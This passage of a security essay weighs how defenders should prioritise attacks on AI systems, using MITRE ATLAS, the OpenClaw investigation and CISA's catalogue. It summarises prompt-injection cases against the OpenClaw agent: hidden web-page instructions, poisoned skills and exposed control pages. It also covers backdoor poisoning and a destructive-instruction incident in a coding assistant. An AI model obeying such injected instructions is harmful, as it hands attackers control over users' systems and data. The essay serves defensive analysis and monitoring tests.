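In the right-hand column, a company that faces attacks on 1% of inputs should accept almost any robust model, even one that is wrong about half the time. A company that faces attacks on 0.01% of inputs should accept only a robust model that is nearly as accurate as the ordinary one. Both companies would find the same technique in ATLAS with the same label.

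Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, a successful attack costs $100, and the robust model is 5 percentage points less accurate. Over a million inputs, the robust model saves about $40,000 if 0.1% of them are attacks and loses about $41,000 if 0.01% are. These figures exclude the cost of training. Raff and colleagues say that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one.

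The equation favors robust models because it assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. If only 33% succeeded, which is the highest rate in the realistic tests that Raff and colleagues cite, the break-even figure would fall from 48 points to about 14.

A defender can't get p from ATLAS. A case study records that somebody carried out an attack, but usually not how many attempts they made or how many honest inputs the system handled in the same period. Raff and colleagues don't have figures for p either, and use their own judgement to rate it "low", "medium" or roughly zero for different types of attack. They put it at roughly zero for all poisoning, partly because an attacker who has to alter a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. That argument looks weaker now that Souly and colleagues have planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. The share of inputs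 is also an awkward measure for poisoning, because one poisoned dataset can affect every later answer.

A company can get further by asking how common attacks would have to be for the robust model to pay:

p = c_n·z / (c_a(A − z) + c_n·z)

In the $1 and $100 example, the answer is about 1 input in 1,800. Judging whether attacks are more or less common than this is easier than estimating p from nothing. Raff and colleagues also recommend that companies carefully check a random sample of predictions, which gives an upper limit on p. If the company checked about 5,400 random inputs and found no attacks, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,800 were attacks. It would need to check twice as many if its checkers recognised only half of the attacks, and the result wouldn't rule out attacks that began later.

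Raff and colleagues recommend considering robust models mainly for governments and their suppliers, companies such as banks that offer attackers a large reward, and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They also expect that, as companies fix their ordinary weaknesses, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### MITRE's search for the likeliest attacks on OpenClaw

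In February 2026 MITRE tried to prioritise attacks on a real product. Its *OpenClaw Investigation* (MITRE (2026)) used four cases:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Jamieson O'Reilly | Found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the internet, read stored credentials and got an agent to run commands |
| 26 January | Jamieson O'Reilly | Published a poisoned skill on the marketplace |
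| 1 February | The security company DepthFirst | Showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer |
| 3 February | The security company HiddenLayer | Hid instructions in a web page that made OpenClaw take orders from a remote server |

MITRE's data file labels all four OpenClaw cases as exercises, and none was an attack by an adversary. Yet MITRE's introduction to the investigation calls them "critical incidents", and Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says the team worked out which techniques "adversaries rely on". Outside MITRE, the security vendor Adversa AI calls them "four confirmed attack cases" in its article *OpenClaw attacks* (2026). Someone who read only these descriptions would probably think criminals had attacked OpenClaw four times.

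MITRE matched the steps in each case to techniques in ATLAS and treated the most frequently observed techniques as the most likely. Common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, making an agent use its tools, and changing an agent's configuration. MITRE also treated maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood".

The frequencies come from only four demonstrations by three parties, so they measure what researchers chose to try. A fifth demonstration could have changed their order.

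The maturity ratings don't support the choice either. In the investigation's table, MITRE rates prompt injection and changing the configuration as Demonstrated. The techniques it rates as Realized are compromising the supply chain and sending data out through an agent's tools, and it names neither as common. MITRE's two methods of finding likely attacks therefore give different answers.

If a defender counts only adversaries' attacks, no cases remain and there is nothing to rank. Incidents from other sources don't support most of MITRE's choices either. In the July 2026 data, direct prompt injection is marked Realized, but indirect injection, making an agent use its tools, and changing an agent's configuration are still only marked Demonstrated.

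The evidence about adversaries points to poisoned add-ons. The theft of emails through the postmark-mcp package worked this way, and Conscia, a company that sells IT security services, describes a much larger campaign against OpenClaw users. It reports 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, 12% of the marketplace, and says most of them delivered malware that steals data from Macs. MITRE's four cases don't include this campaign. A ranking based on what adversaries have done would put poisoned skills first, although only one of the four demonstrations used one. Prompt injection would move back up the ranking if the criminals' skills worked by giving the agent instructions, but the number of skills doesn't show whether they did.

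Even the figures for poisoned skills need careful reading. According to MITRE's investigation, O'Reilly's skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour after he exploited flaws in the marketplace's interface, but MITRE's data file lists 16 users who downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. Most of those downloads therefore probably didn't put anyone at risk, and anyone who judged the danger by the download count could have overestimated it by a factor of about 250. The figure of 341 malicious skills isn't a count of victims either.

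The investigation is much more useful as a list of what could go wrong. MITRE published it six days after the last demonstration, and some of the fixes were easy enough to be worth making without knowing how common the attacks were. According to Conscia, an update had already fixed the flaw behind the malicious link. Installing that update and taking the control page off the public internet made sense for almost anyone, even if no criminal had yet tried either attack.

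### What a list of exploited flaws gains and misses

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a catalogue that excludes exercises altogether. It lists flaws in ordinary software that attackers have exploited, and one copy of CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* has 1,391 entries. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must meet three conditions:

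1. It has a CVE number.
2. There is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in the wild.
3. There is a clear way to fix it, such as an update from the maker.

Failed attempts count as exploitation, and so do attacks on a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. Scanning for the flaw, research on it and proofs of concept do not count.

The rule saves defenders a great deal of work. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the order that set up the list for US government agencies, says that attackers have used less than 4% of all known flaws. Agencies normally have two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dates from before 2021. The list also corrects a weakness of severity scores, which don't reflect whether anyone uses a flaw. Some highly rated flaws have only worked in a laboratory, while attackers have done serious damage by combining several flaws rated medium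 or low.

One drawback of the rule is that somebody usually has to be attacked first. Attackers had used 42% of the exploited flaws by the day the flaws became public, and 75% within 28 days. CISA says it adds a flaw within 24 hours of learning that someone has exploited it, but an organisation that waits for the listing may still be too late. The list also leaves out exploited flaws that have no CVE number or no fix. When CISA gave the 4% figure, there were more than 160,000 CVEs, so if the true share was close to 4%, attackers had used about 6,400 of them. The list has only 1,391 entries.

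Readers can't always check the evidence for a catalogue entry. SecurityWeek noted that some flaws on CISA's list had no public reports of exploitation, although CISA confirmed that attackers had used every one. CISA can use private information from security companies and other governments, so its list is more complete than one based only on public reports. ATLAS at least gives readers a description of each case.

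The same three conditions would exclude much of ATLAS, including real attacks:

| Attack in ATLAS | CVE number | Evidence of hostile use | Clear fix | Would CISA's rule admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious link against OpenClaw | Yes | Only a demonstration in ATLAS | An update | Not on this evidence |
| Destructive code in Amazon's programming assistant | Yes | An attempt that failed | An update | Probably |
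| Altered logos on phishing pages | None known | Yes | None that stops every variation | No |
| Copying of Claude | None known | Yes, according to Anthropic | No update would solve it | No |

CISA's approach suits ordinary software because many organisations run identical copies. If an attacker exploits a flaw in one copy, the same attack will probably work on the others, and the same update will fix them all. An ATLAS technique such as Evade AI Model covers thousands of different models, so an attack that works on one is only weak evidence that the rest are vulnerable.

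Like ATLAS, CISA's list doesn't supply p. One exploitation is enough for a listing, and CISA says a new listing doesn't mean it is currently seeing attacks. CISA removes a flaw from the list only if the update causes a worse problem, and restores it once the maker has fixed that problem. CISA also tells organisations that the list shouldn't be the only factor in their decisions.

### Should defenders hide everything that isn't Realized?

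The maturity filter on the ATLAS website lets defenders do something similar to CISA by hiding every technique that isn't Realized.

The best argument for starting with Realized techniques is that most security teams can't deal with everything. Many of these techniques are ordinary intrusions, such as phishing and the use of stolen accounts, which companies already know how to defend against. Those defences also help against attacks that nobody has used yet. O'Reilly's route into OpenClaw, for example, began with control pages that anyone on the internet could reach. A company that hasn't secured its accounts and servers would gain little from studying backdoors.

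The filter is much less selective than CISA's list, though. Of the 142 techniques in the range counted earlier, 57 are Realized, so the filter would remove 60% of them. CISA's list, which keeps only flaws that attackers have used, removes more than 96% of ordinary flaws. The 57 also include broad techniques rated Realized because of one crude variant.

More seriously, the filter hides attacks for poor reasons. It hides Deepfake-Assisted Phishing because the technique is rated Feasible, even though its own entry mentions large losses. It also hides indirect prompt injection, although a victim might not notice such an attack or might keep it secret. Hiding a technique amounts to setting p to zero in the cost model. That is reasonable for some techniques, but the lack of a public incident is weak evidence that p is zero when detection and reporting rates are low.

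I think a defender should use the filter to choose what to fix first, but not to decide what to ignore. After dealing with the Realized techniques that apply to its systems, a company should look at the Demonstrated ones and ask whether an attacker could reach the system and would gain by attacking it. A company whose assistant reads outside email and can make payments should defend against indirect prompt injection now, because one successful attack could be expensive and requiring a person to approve each payment takes fairly little effort. If the assistant only summarises public web pages for one employee, the company can deal with the same technique later.

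### Testing whether anyone would notice

A defender who wants to test their monitoring needs a procedure to repeat, and exercises are often the better source. HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw gives a defender several separate things to check:

1. The agent reads a web page containing text that imitates OpenClaw's own control markers. Most monitoring will see an ordinary page visit.
2. The model calls a tool that can run commands without restriction. A log of the agent's actions should show the call soon after the visit.
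3. The resulting script adds instructions to the text that OpenClaw will receive at the start of future sessions. Software that watches for changed files could catch this.
4. The agent keeps taking new commands from the attacker's server. Network monitoring could show repeated connections to an unfamiliar address.

A company that missed the first step could still stop the attacker from keeping control by catching the third. A defender who knew only that the technique was "LLM Prompt Injection" wouldn't know to check the files.

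Some incident records also contain enough detail to test defences. MITRE's entry on Amazon's programming assistant includes the full instructions for the agent and the settings that let it act without asking permission. A security team could run the agent with these instructions and settings on an isolated computer filled with worthless files, and see whether the team's security software raises an alarm before the agent deletes the files. Because the original code never ran, the test would also show what the attack might have done.

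MITRE's scripts for imitating attacks on AI systems will make such tests easier. According to Cunningham and Dotter, users can choose which model to test, and MITRE plans to connect the scripts to Caldera, its tool for automating attacks in security tests.

Catching one version of a technique in a test doesn't show that a defender can catch the others. Defenders often colour in a matrix to show which techniques they can detect, and they may count a technique as covered when they have one rule that catches one version of it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describes measuring how many ways of carrying out a technique the defences cover, and how well. The page with Sundar's announcement also links to a case study of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government connects to China, in which high coverage of ATT&CK techniques hid such gaps. For prompt injection, a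 company could try the same hidden instructions in an email, a web page, a PDF and a skill, and record which of the four its staff noticed.
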